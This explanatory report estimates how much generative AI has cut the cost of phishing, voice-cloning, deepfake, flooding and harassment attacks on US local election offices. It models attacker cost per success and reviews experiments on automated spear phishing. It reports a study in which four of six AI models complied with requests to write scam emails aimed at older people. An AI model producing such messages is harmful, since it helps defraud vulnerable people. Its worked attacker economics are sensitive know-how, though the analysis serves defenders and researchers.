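# How much has AI lowered the cost of attacks on local election officials?

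## Attacks on local election offices and the claim about AI

County, city and town officials run elections in the United States, including those for president and Congress. They keep the voter rolls, send out ballots, train poll workers and count the votes. Attackers were sending these officials deceptive emails, and in some cases threats, well before late 2022, when generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request) became widely available. In January 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that helps states and localities protect election systems, forecast that generative AI would probably bring no new risks to that year's elections, but would let attackers use familiar methods faster, with more sophistication and at much lower cost (CISA, 2024). How far that holds for a local office depends on the kind of office and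 the attacks it faces.

### Who runs elections locally

The Constitution leaves congressional elections to the states, but Congress can change the rules. State legislatures write the rules, and each state has a chief election official, often the secretary of state. But states rarely conduct the voting themselves, according to *Helping America Vote* (2025), by the National Conference of State Legislatures and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission. In 26 states a single local official, usually a county clerk or auditor, runs elections. In eight states a local board runs them, and the other 16 divide the work among several offices. In Alabama, for example, the sheriff, the probate judge, the clerk of the circuit court and a board of registrars share it. Counties have the main responsibility for elections in 36 states, according to the National Association of Counties' *2026 Intergovernmental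 Roundtable* (2026). In parts of New England and the Midwest, cities, towns and townships run elections.

Published counts of local election jurisdictions differ by several thousand. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026), which summarises the federal survey of election offices, reports 6,461. *Today's Election Administration Landscape* (Gronke, Manson and colleagues, 2025), which reports on an annual academic survey of local officials, counts 3,007 counties and nearly 5,000 municipalities and townships. An older figure of about 10,000, still in use, dates back at least to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most Election Jurisdictions Have Small Populations* (2013), which gave 10,072, including 6,932 townships in seven states. The Pew and Gronke totals for counties are close, so the difference between them is mostly in the number of very small places counted. Roughly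 8,000 is a reasonable working number, and it is small for a mass mailing.

The offices on that list vary widely in size. Los Angeles County has more than 5.8 million registered voters, while the smallest jurisdictions have fewer than 100. Three quarters of local election officials serve about 8% of the country's voters. According to the Elections & Voting Information Center's *Workload and Staffing*, one official works alone in 34% of jurisdictions and has one colleague in another 17%; more than four fifths of offices have five or fewer staff. For many of these officials, elections are a side duty. Gronke and colleagues found that officials in the smallest offices spend about four hours a week on elections in quiet periods and about 20 during an election, and that they spend most of their remaining time on property records and similar work. Few small offices have a security specialist. The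 Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023), an expert brief from a policy institute that works on voting, said that they often depend on other county or municipal departments for computer support.

The effect of an attack depends partly on the size of the office. A hundred unusual letters in October would be a nuisance to a county with a records department but a serious problem for a clerk who works alone. The Elections & Voting Information Center's *2023 LEO Survey* found that 2% of officials serve half of all registered voters, so an attacker who wants to disrupt voting for as many people as possible can ignore most offices. The number of offices attacked therefore may not indicate how many voters are affected.

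Nearly all of these offices are easy to find, because voters have to be able to reach them. To draw its survey samples, the same research center starts with the federal survey's list and scrapes the websites of secretaries of state, one state at a time. This produced a list of 7,834 jurisdictions for 2023. The center has used this method since 2019, so anyone with modest programming skill could have compiled a near-complete target list before the current AI tools existed. AI can therefore have saved an attacker only a little work in finding these offices.

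Much of what the offices hold is public too. Public records laws require them to release many documents on request. Cait Conley, then a senior adviser at CISA, told state and local officials in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2024 Elections and Foreign Influence* (2024) that most voter registration data is publicly or commercially available, and that criminals sometimes present such data as proof of a hack that never took place. Officials also speak in public to explain procedures and announce results, and a forger can use the recordings as samples of their faces and voices. CISA advises officials to make personal social media accounts private and to ask public records websites to remove their personal information, but offices still need to keep their phone numbers public.

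### The attacks

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to obtain passwords or access, and spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient. An intruder who gets in this way can copy files, watch what staff type, or install ransomware, which locks an office's files until someone pays. Conley said of the ransomware cases that "election offices are offices too," meaning that the criminals were looking for anyone to extort. Other intruders have chosen election offices on purpose. The Brennan Center recounts that days before the 2016 election, Russian military intelligence sent infected attachments to 122 local election officials from addresses that seemed to belong to an election vendor. Chatbots did not become widely available until six years later.

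Impersonation overlaps with phishing but has other uses. A caller may pose as a colleague to get a password, or someone may copy a county's website to give voters the wrong polling place. Voice cloning, which uses recordings of a person to generate speech that sounds like them, makes the caller harder to doubt. Fabricated media are usually meant for the public and include forged documents and deepfakes (realistic AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images or video of something that did not happen). Officials who spoke to the Brennan Center worried that someone would alter real footage of election workers to show them destroying ballots.

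Threats reach officials by phone, email and post. Conley said that in 2024 election offices received letters containing fentanyl or suspicious white powder, and that officials were also swatted, meaning someone made a false emergency report to send armed police to their address. None of this requires much technology. These attacks can frighten officials into leaving the job, and swatting puts both the official and the police at risk.

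Public records requests and mass voter challenges can also use up staff time through legal channels. Anyone may file a records request, and the office must deal with it. After the 2020 election, activists looking for evidence of fraud sent the same requests to many offices at once, according to the Brennan Center. Many states also let a private citizen dispute another person's right to be on the voter roll, and in a mass challenge someone submits hundreds or thousands of names together. Both procedures have legitimate uses, and most people who use them are not attacking anyone. Calling a batch of requests an attack requires evidence that the sender meant to burden the office, or at least a request for more records than the sender could possibly mean to read.

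Flooding is a cruder kind of attack. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many computers send a website so much traffic that it stops working, and fake calls can do the same to a phone line. Voters may then be unable to look up a polling place, and unofficial results may be late. As Conley stressed, these attacks do not affect the votes or the count.

### CISA's forecast

CISA's *Risk in Focus*, the fact sheet that contains the forecast, is dated 18 January 2024 and written for election officials. Its main table lists possible malicious uses of AI under headings for election processes, offices, officials and vendors. The table below groups the entries that concern local offices by type of attack and adds what CISA said about each type elsewhere in the fact sheet.

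| Attack | AI uses that CISA described |
|---|---|
| Phishing and intrusion | Better spear phishing of officials and staff; malware, perhaps of a kind that security software detects less easily |
| Impersonation | Cloned voices of office staff, to gain access to sensitive information; audio or video of "officials" misinforming the public |
| Fabricated media | Compromising deepfake videos of officials; convincing fake election records |
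| Threats and swatting | Faster collection of personal information for doxing (publishing someone's private details); nothing on swatting |
| Records requests | No entry in the table; advice elsewhere to put human-verification tests on request forms |
| Mass voter challenges | Nothing |
| Flooding | Scripted fake calls in cloned voices that overwhelm call centers; more effective denial-of-service attacks |

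CISA worded the entries as possibilities, saying that AI "could" do each of these things. The fact sheet's examples of real misuse come from outside election offices and involve propaganda and fraud, including the theft of US$243,000 from a British company using faked audio of a chief executive. CISA's forecast also has little or nothing specific on swatting, records requests and voter challenges, which take up a good deal of officials' attention.

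CISA made two claims about the list as a whole and hedged only the first. It wrote that generative AI would "likely not introduce new risks" for the 2024 election cycle, though it might amplify existing ones. It also wrote that the tactics are old, but that AI allows attackers to use them "with greater speed and sophistication and for a much lower cost".

CISA did not say how much lower the cost is. The fact sheet gives no prices and no estimate of what the same attacks cost without generative AI. Its closest support is a statement that AI-written English lowers the marginal costs of foreign influence operations (the cost of one more attempt once a campaign has been set up). That statement cites a blog post by the security company Mandiant, whose title describes attackers' use of generative AI as still limited. CISA also did not distinguish between attacks that took money or skill and attacks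 that were already almost free. AI could save little on a hoax emergency call or a copied-and-pasted records request, which cost very little in 2020, but it could save more on a convincing imitation of a particular clerk's voice.

CISA's defensive advice fits the view that the risks were familiar. The agency recommended multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), email authentication and confirming sensitive requests through a second channel, and noted that experts had urged many of the same practices for years. But in one heading it also advised offices to plan for AI-generated content to exceed their capacity to respond. This is a different concern, because a small office can run out of capacity even when everything it faces is familiar.

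Iranga Kahangama, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, soon expressed the same view. Government Executive's *AI is creating ‘more sophisticated’ but not unprecedented election threats* reported Kahangama's remarks at a CSIS event, *Defending Democracy* (2024), on 29 March. AI was "not necessarily introducing a new threat or risk in and of itself", Kahangama said, but gave adversaries a faster and more personalised way to use known tactics. Because both statements come from the same department, the second only weakly confirms the first. Kahangama also thought that more polished phishing emails might be a little more believable, which would make staff more likely to click. That concerns how often an attack works, which is separate from what it costs to send.

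The Brennan Center had reached a similar position in October 2023, after interviewing election officials and security experts. The computer scientist Ron Rivest told its researchers that generative AI "is really an amplifier", because an adversary can produce more high-quality output with less effort. The center went further than CISA on who might benefit, and expected a lone domestic antagonist to be able to attack election offices with far fewer resources than before.

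### Three questions

These statements combine claims that need different evidence. One claim is about the attacker's costs. The useful measure is cost per success, which is everything an attacker spends on a campaign divided by the number of attempts that achieve their aim. An experiment can estimate parts of this, for instance by comparing how long people and software take to write phishing emails and what share of recipients click on each kind, but it cannot show that anyone has sent such an email to a county clerk.

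Cheaper tools make more attacks on election offices possible, but attackers also need a reason to choose an election office over, say, a bank. Even if attacks have increased, AI may not be the cause. Claims that the 2020 election was stolen brought threats and many records requests to local offices before most people had heard of chatbots. Staff can see from an office's log that the volume rose, but they can seldom tell what software the senders used.

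Whether AI has made new kinds of attack possible depends largely on what counts as new. Strictly, a new kind of attack is one that has no documented precedent or that was impossible at any realistic price before generative AI. If the aim, the route and the kind of victim were all documented before late 2022, a fall in the time or money needed is a speed-up rather than a new kind of attack, however large the fall. By this standard, a phone call in a cloned voice is not new, since the British company lost its money that way in 2019. The standard is demanding, and the distinction may not matter to a clerk who hears a supervisor's voice ask for a password.

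It also leaves out people who could not have carried out an old attack without AI because they lacked the skill or money. Conley had this case in mind on election night in 2024, when, according to *CISA's Conley* (Livesay, 2024), the adviser said that generative AI had lowered the barrier to using cyber tools and running disinformation campaigns but had not brought anything fundamentally new. Someone who gets over that barrier is a new attacker using an old attack, so AI's effect would appear in the targeted office's log as one more attempt.

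## What a fall in attack cost means and how to calculate it

An attacker pays once to get ready, pays again for each attempt, and gains nothing from the attempts that fail. Cost per success takes all of this into account:

cost per success = (F + n × m) / (n × p)

F is the set-up cost, such as the cost of collecting addresses and registering a look-alike web domain. The attacker makes n attempts, each with a marginal cost of m and a chance p of success.

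The changes CISA forecasts would affect several of these terms. Lower cost means a smaller F or m, while more sophistication should mean a higher p. Greater speed lowers m if the attacker pays people by the hour. Speed also matters because elections have fixed dates, which the formula doesn't account for. A forged notice that takes three weeks to prepare is useless to an attacker who starts on the Friday before the vote.

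### An invented example

Suppose an attacker sends tailored emails to 1,000 local election offices to steal passwords. (All the figures in this example are made up.) Setting up costs $500, and 5% of the emails get a password. Without AI, someone spends half an hour reading each office's website and writing the email, which costs $15 per office. The attacker spends $15,500 in total and gets 50 passwords, at $310 each.

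With AI, the marginal cost falls to 50 cents, mostly for checking and sending. (*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) put the cost of the text alone at $0.002 to $0.004 per email.) The attacker now spends $1,000 for the same 50 passwords, or $20 each, a fall of 94%.

The saving depends heavily on the size of the campaign:

| Offices targeted | Cost per success without AI | Cost per success with AI | Fall |
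|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,300 | $1,010 | 22% |
| 1,000 | $310 | $20 | 94% |
| 8,000 | $301 | $11 | 96% |

An attacker targeting ten offices in one closely fought state saves little, because most of the money goes on setting up. AI would have to reduce the setup cost, F, as well to make much difference.

The calculation so far has kept p at 5%. If the AI-written emails were worse, p could drop to about 0.3% before each password cost $310 again. But the attacker would then get only three passwords from 1,000 offices instead of 50. Even writing to all of the country's roughly 8,000 local jurisdictions would yield only about 26. An attacker who wants election offices soon runs out of them, and so can't make up for worse emails by sending more, as a spammer with millions of addresses can.

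A lower cost also has to matter to the attacker. For criminals who want money, *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. A ransomware gang that expects $5,000 from each stolen password would have gone ahead at $310, and a prankster who values one at $10 will not bother even at $20. AI changes the decision only for attackers who value a password at between $20 and $310. Many of those who target election offices are not after money, and a volunteer may count evenings as free. But a thousand emails at half an hour each take 500 hours, so AI mainly saves a volunteer time.

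### Savings on one step

A password is rarely the attacker's final goal. Suppose each success leads to another $200 of human work, such as searching the office's files and negotiating a ransom. The cost per success then falls from $510 to $220 with AI, or by 57%. Even if the emails became free and the set-up cost stayed the same, it would fall only to $210, because writing the emails accounted for $300 of the original $510. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step cannot save more than that step's share of the whole.

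In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed measuring costs stage by stage. They divide an attack into seven stages, from studying the target to acting on what the attacker has found. They use breach records and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill, and then test how far AI reduces the cost of those stages. A model that writes excellent emails makes little difference to an attack whose bottleneck comes after the attacker has logged in.

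Some evidence on where criminals use AI comes from *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), which studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web forum. It found 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI between 2018 and January 2026, of which 682 were in the hacking community and only eight were in the two communities devoted to exploiting banks and laundering money. Those two communities are small, but only about 0.05% of their posts and comments mentioned AI, against 1% in the hacking community. These counts measure discussion of AI rather than its effect on costs, and people who launder money may prefer to discuss their methods in private. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if AI had mostly helped with the early steps. An AI agent that could do the work after the login would also reduce the remaining $200.

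### The attacker's cost and the office's cost

Some attacks were almost free before AI. Suppose an activist spends $100 worth of time drafting a public records request and two cents sending each of 1,000 copies. If the aim is to make election offices deal with the request, nearly every copy succeeds, because the law requires offices to do so. Each success costs about 12 cents, and software that made sending free would reduce that to about 10 cents.

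Ready-made material limits the savings in ordinary cybercrime too. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examined AI use in criminal forums and chat channels, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts. It found that people with little skill got little out of AI coding tools because ready-made scripts served them better.

But AI can make an attack more burdensome without making it cheaper. When many offices receive the same records request, a state official can draft one answer for all of them. The Brennan Center pointed out that this becomes much harder if AI words every request differently and spreads them over many topics. Suppose, as an invented example, that an office needs half an hour to handle a request with a shared answer and three hours to handle a unique one, and that staff time costs $30 an hour. A thousand identical requests would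 cost the offices $15,000, and a thousand varied ones would cost $90,000. The activist spends about $120 in both cases, so the attacker's cost doesn't reflect the sixfold increase in what the offices pay.

*Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), a paper about decoy computer systems, argues for judging such defences by their "cost exchange", meaning the cost they impose on the attacker compared with their cost to the defender. The same idea can apply to a records request form. If the human-verification test that CISA recommended took two minutes of someone's time, worth 50 cents, the activist's cost per success would rise from 12 cents to 62 cents. That is about five times as much but still very little, and members of the public with honest requests would also have to take the test.

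Offices also pay for attacks that fail. In the phishing example, 950 of the 1,000 emails fail, but someone may still have to read and report them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that defenders keep paying for security tools, monitoring and training while an attacker's cost per message approaches zero. A lower attack price also does not reduce the damage when an attack succeeds. An office that loses its files to ransomware faces the same recovery work whether the password cost the attacker $310 or $20.

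### Musser's model and a later one

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) is an early attempt to use real figures. It is about propagandists who write short social media posts, not people who attack election offices, but the same reasoning applies to any attack that needs a lot of text.

Without AI, the cost of a post is w / L, where w is the writer's hourly wage and L is the number of posts written per hour. Musser took both from press reports and job advertisements, mostly about the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda company. In these sources, wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour. The average cost came to 44 cents a post.

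With AI, a language model writes drafts and a person approves or rejects them. The cost of a usable post is then

(w / (α × L) + IC) / u

where α is how many times faster a person can generate and review a draft than write a post from scratch, IC is the computing cost of a draft, and u is the share of drafts that are good enough to use. (Musser calls this share p, but it is not the chance that an attack succeeds.) No one had measured α for propagandists, so Musser assumed a range of 2 to 10, based largely on studies of programmers. Computing costs are tiny compared with wages, so AI saves money roughly when α is greater than 1 / u. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, for example, at least one draft in four has to be usable.

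Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. On average, AI began to save money when 25% of drafts were usable, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%. When 75% were usable, the cost per post fell by more than 67%. A campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

That works out to a saving of 30 cents a post. At that rate, a propagandist who sent one message to each of the roughly 8,000 local election jurisdictions would save about $2,400. A tailored phishing email takes longer to write than a social media post, so the saving on each would be larger. If it were $14.50, as in the invented example, the total across all the jurisdictions would be $116,000. That sum is trivial for a government, but very few individuals could have paid it.

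Musser's estimate covers only the cost of writing posts. Musser acknowledges that running a network of fake accounts may cost more than writing its posts, and that AI would save less where a campaign is already heavily automated, as when accounts linked to Egypt and Saudi Arabia posted many Quran quotations. The model estimates m in the formula above but leaves out p, the chance that a post persuades anyone, so it cannot give a cost per success.

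The fall in computing prices since 2023 makes little difference to Musser's result, because wages made up most of the cost. Removing the human reviewer would matter much more, cutting the cost of a post from 44 cents to about one cent, but in 2023 Musser considered full automation unrealistic for most campaigns. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes attackers using a single AI system to research many targets and write to each of them. A saving of 67% is therefore probably now too low an estimate for the writing step.

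Musser also asked whether AI companies could raise the cost again by catching propagandists and closing their accounts. If propagandists' only alternative were writing by hand, a company would have to catch about 4% of outputs to make its model not worth using. But if a slightly worse model is free to download, propagandists can switch to it.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes the steps that Musser left out. In two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, the researchers found that chatbots changed people's political views about as much as campaign videos did. They then paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat. Each conversation cost $3.68. Nearly all of that went on getting people to talk to the chatbot, and only about five cents went on the AI, so making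 the AI free would have saved little more than 1%.

One study estimated that persuading a voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, depending on how people were recruited, and $100 with video advertisements. This comparison is fragile because it assumes that chatbots work as well in real life as in the survey, but that videos keep only 1% of their effect. That 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts consulted. At their median estimate of 14%, the videos would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, less than the chatbot.

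Reaching an election office costs much less than reaching a voter, because officials have to open their mail and answer the phone. Writing is therefore probably a larger share of the cost of attacking an office, so cheaper writing should save more there than it did for Chen and colleagues.

### Why incident counts do not reveal cost

Counting attacks can't replace these calculations, because a count combines several factors that AI could change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) treats the risk from a type of cyberattack as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the harm from each success. AI could raise any of them. In the paper's nine models, which rest on estimates by experts and by language models used in place of experts, no single factor explained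 most of the increase in risk. The authors advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

A count of reported incidents also depends on how many attacks people notice and report. Suppose attackers make 2,000 attempts on election offices, staff notice 20% of them, and they report half of what they notice. The count would be 200. If training helps staff notice 40% the next year, the count would rise to 400 even if the attackers did nothing differently. If the organisation that collects the reports shuts down, the count may drop to zero while the attacks continue.

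Attack counts can also change because attackers' motives change. In *2024 Election Threat Landscape* (2024), the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), which collected incident reports from US election offices, expected politically motivated hackers to target elections more often that year. It attributed this to the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, which have nothing to do with the cost of an attack. Better defences can raise or lower a count, since a good email filter stops messages before staff see them, but attackers may respond by sending more.

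It is easy to attribute a rise in attacks to the wrong cause. The Brennan Center's 2023 brief cites the security company Zscaler, which reported that phishing rose 47% in 2022 and named AI as a major reason. But ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and hardly anyone was using the language models that existed before then, so AI can explain little of the rise over the whole year.

The share of attacks that involve AI does not show how much AI has lowered their cost. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, quotes an industry figure that 82.6% of the phishing emails analysed showed signs of AI. That share could have risen from zero even if attackers sent no more emails than before and only changed how they wrote them.

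Prices are better evidence if there is something to compare them with. The Brennan Center noted that WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, cost about $70 a month, which is one part of an attacker's set-up cost. To know whether WormGPT saved the attacker money, we would also need the price of the phishing kit or hired writer it replaced.

### Speed-up, new attacker or new kind of attack

An attack is a speed-up if its aim, route and kind of victim all have a documented precedent from before late 2022. Any attack looks unprecedented if it is described in enough detail, so it seems more sensible to ask whether the old defences still work than to look for an exact match. *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024) reports on a December 2023 exercise in Arizona. In one scenario, a fake recording of a state official told offices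 to keep polling places open because of a court order that did not exist. By the second day, many participants were asking callers for credentials and checking instructions in group chats with the secretary of state's office. Those checks would also have exposed a human impostor, so the fake recording counts as a speed-up even if no earlier case has exactly the same details. Such recordings could also bring in new attackers, since the exercise used only free or cheap tools that took no special skill.

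New attackers are hard to identify. People who could not code were already renting malware or copying it from forums before Cait Conley of CISA said in June 2024, as Semafor reported, "You don't need to know how to code anymore to leverage malware." Hughes and colleagues found that AI had not much lowered the skill needed for cybercrime, though it had helped more with running bots and writing fraudulent messages. Their evidence concerns early use, and the tools have improved quickly since. To count a clumsy attacker with an AI tool as new, one would have to show that this person could not have managed with a rented service or a free script.

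The fall in cost is most difficult to calculate when AI changes the scale of an attack. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers used to choose between a careful attack on a few valuable targets and a crude attack on many, because they could not afford to attack everyone carefully, and that AI makes this affordable. They tested this on half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A language model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a standard search tool, but it cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the search tool. It also found an executive's affair, which a blackmailer could use.

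At $15 each, tailored emails to all 8,000 election jurisdictions would have cost $120,000 without AI. Russian military intelligence, which targeted some of these offices in 2016, could have paid that, so if it emailed every office today, AI would be speeding up an existing attacker. A lone activist who did the same with AI for $4,500 would probably be a new attacker.

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish AI that gives more people the skill to attack from AI that makes attacks faster and more numerous. These categories correspond roughly to new attackers and speed-ups. But they also list "novel risks" from autonomous systems, including automated research on targets. Under the test used here, an AI agent that takes familiar steps against a familiar kind of victim is still a speed-up, however little a human does.

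Greater scale could produce a new kind of attack if no amount of money could have bought that scale before. For example, an AI imitating a county clerk might call 100,000 of the county's voters on the evening before an election, talk with each for three minutes, answer their questions, and send them to the wrong polling place. Recorded calls could not answer questions, and making the calls live in four hours without AI would have taken 1,250 people who could all imitate the same clerk.

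## Experiments with AI-written phishing and cloned voices

Experiments can measure two terms of the cost formula: the price of one more attempt and the share of attempts that work. Most of these experiments test phishing, where researchers can count clicks. Studies of cloned voices usually measure only whether listeners notice that the voice is fake.

### A tool that did the whole job

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that looked people up online, wrote each person an email and sent it. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field and expected marketing emails. They did not know the emails would be phishing or that the researchers would count clicks. The researchers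 randomly divided the volunteers into four groups of about 25.

| Group | Email | Clicked the link | Minutes of human work per email, as used in the profit estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An ordinary phishing email that mentioned a research seminar | 12% | 15 |
| Human expert | One email about research jobs, written by specialists | 54% | 30 |
| AI | A separate email for each person, based on an automatic profile | 54% | 1 |
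| AI with human check | The same, with a person correcting mistakes | 56% | 4.4 |

The AI emails did as well as the experts' email, but the groups were small. With 25 people, the 95% interval around 54% runs from about 35% to 72%, so the AI emails could have been much worse than the experts' email, or better. Only 60 of the 101 volunteers either clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Some of the other 41 may not have been reading their email, in which case the true rates were higher.

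The tool's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the volunteers. For 8% it found the right person but little information, and for 4% it described someone else. The details volunteers gave when they signed up made them easy to find. A county clerk's name and job, which are usually on the county website, would help an attacker just as much.

The researchers did the same job by hand for four people to measure how much work the tool saved. Researching each person took 23 minutes and writing the email took 10. Correcting the AI's work took less than three minutes per email, 92% less time. Without human correction, each AI-written email cost about four cents.

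AI had needed more help a year earlier. In IBM's 2023 test, which Heiding and colleagues cite, ChatGPT's phishing emails were nearly as convincing as those a person wrote. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier study from Heiding's group, up to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by the AI model GPT-4, compared with up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques. That study estimated the cost of a fully automated spear phishing email at 34 cents. The group judged that 25% of its AI emails from 2023 needed no changes, compared with 71% in 2024.

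The 2024 comparison with human experts probably overstates how much AI saves. The experts wrote one email that suited students in any field and sent it to their whole group, but the profit estimate assumes 30 minutes of work for every recipient. Spread over 25 people, half an hour is 72 seconds each, close to the one minute assumed for the AI. A single email could also suit many election offices, since they do similar work to similar deadlines. The Russian emails of 2016 used one vendor's name for every recipient. An attacker who can use the same pretext for every clerk has little tailoring to automate with AI.

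### Fifty times the profit

Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They assumed a successful attack brings in $136. They had no criminal data on the share of clicks that lead to a payment, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, ranging from 0.6% to 7.9%. In the most favourable case, an attacker who could otherwise earn a Russian wage makes $339 an hour with AI and $6 an hour by hand.

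Those figures are profits per hour of the attacker's time. Per email, the same assumptions give a profit of $5.64 with AI and $3.08 by hand, which is less than twice as much. The hourly figure matters to an attacker with an endless supply of targets, but there are only about 8,000 local election jurisdictions. Emailing all of them would yield a profit of about $45,000 with AI and $25,000 by hand. The researchers valued their 260 hours of developing the tool at $16,120, which would use up most of the difference.

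Under the middle assumption, that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, an attacker would need 10,213 targets to recover the cost of the tool, which is more than the number of election jurisdictions in the country. A criminal would have little reason to build such a tool for election offices alone, but someone who already had one could target them too for a few cents each. The estimate leaves out the work that follows a click, and it does not apply to attackers who want disruption rather than money.

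*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports the same 101 people and click rates, so it is not a replication.

### Trials on thousands of employees

A much larger trial in Germany found lower click rates and a clear advantage for human-written emails. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of the university's regular phishing training. Software searched for public information on each email address and found some for 4,010 people. AI wrote tailored emails to 3,310 of them. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, using the same information and spending seven minutes on each email. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, one written by a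 person and the other by AI.

Among recipients of the hand-tailored emails, 24.2% clicked, compared with 10.0% for the AI-tailored ones. For generic emails, the rate was 4.1% when a person had written the text and 3.7% when AI had, so AI brought no visible benefit when everyone received the same message. AI also does little to lower the cost of a generic email, since it needs writing only once.

The researchers say AI tailoring almost triples the click rate, but the groups they compare differ. Everyone who got a tailored email had some public information online, while most people who got a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to small groups of people who did have public information, and 3.3% to 7.6% of them clicked. Compared with those groups, people who got tailored emails probably clicked at closer to twice the rate.

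Chance may partly explain why AI matched the experts in one trial and fell well short in the other, since the groups in the American study were small. The AI models also differed. Czybik and colleagues ran small, freely available models on their own hardware, partly for privacy and partly because a careful attacker might do the same, while Heiding's group used leading commercial models of 2024. In a small side test at Braunschweig, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models. All of these systems are well behind the best models of late 2026, so 10% is likely too low for an attacker using current tools. The employees had also received a warning a week before the first emails, which probably reduced clicks on every kind of email.

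People with little public information clicked more often, at around 12%, than people with a lot. When the AI had only a few facts, it repeated them, and the email stayed close to the person's real work. When it had more material, it paraphrased, and the email strayed from that work. A clerk in a small county, who may appear online only in a staff directory and some meeting minutes, is more like the people with little public information, so having so little online may not protect the clerk much.

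Other workplace trials have used AI to write one message for many people. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested about 9,000 employees of a large public university with emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation. According to Czybik and colleagues, the AI-written emails could be as effective as human-written ones. They also describe a study by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 recipients in organisations of different sizes. Its click rates passed 30%, particularly in smaller companies, which are more like a county clerk's office than a university is.

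### Older adults and a survey of workers

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers, or about one click for every 22 emails. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, and getting several messages within a few days may have made them more careful. The study shows that AI-written emails can deceive older people, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI does this better or more cheaply than a person.

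The same paper tested whether six AI models would write scam messages aimed at older people. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four complied with at least one kind of request 70% of the time or more. An attacker needs only one model that complies, so refusals by Claude and GPT-5 add little to the cost of an attack.

Tailoring a phishing email can make people more likely to click, but it can also backfire when the details are wrong. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails about their own jobs. When the AI had only the person's workplace, participants said they would click on 31.9% of the emails. When it also had their name, duties, a colleague's name and a shared project, they said they would click on 43.0%. But about a third of the comments on personal details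 were negative, usually because a detail didn't match the person's real work.

Participants were surveyed on what they would do and knew that every email was fake, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than the figures themselves. Much of the information the AI had in the second case is public for an election office: staff names, duties and the projects under way before an election. Francia and colleagues also found that as emails became more personal, participants who would not click were less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. If clerks behave the same way, incident records will miss many of the best-tailored attempts.

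### The cost of a click

The Braunschweig trial gives a cost per attempt and a click rate for both AI and a person, so its figures can go into the cost formula. The AI emails cost $0.03 each. Seven minutes of human work costs $4.03 at $34.55 an hour, the average American wage that Heiding's group used. The table applies these figures to 8,000 election offices and counts a click as a success. The German researchers did not estimate the cost of building their software, so the table shows AI first with no set-up cost and then with the $16,120 from the American study.

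| | By hand | AI, tool already built | AI, tool built for this campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | $0 | $0 | $16,120 |
| Cost per email | $4.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Click rate | 24.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Total cost | $32,250 | $240 | $16,360 |
| Clicks | 1,936 | 800 | 800 |
| Cost per click | $16.66 | $0.30 | $20.45 |

AI cuts the cost of each click on a phishing link by 98% if the tool is free, but raises it by 23% if the attacker has to build the tool for just one campaign. AI and manual phishing cost the same per click when the set-up cost is about $13,000. If the attacker can hire people at the Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, manual phishing costs only $2.64 per click, and AI is cheaper only if the set-up cost is less than about $1,900.

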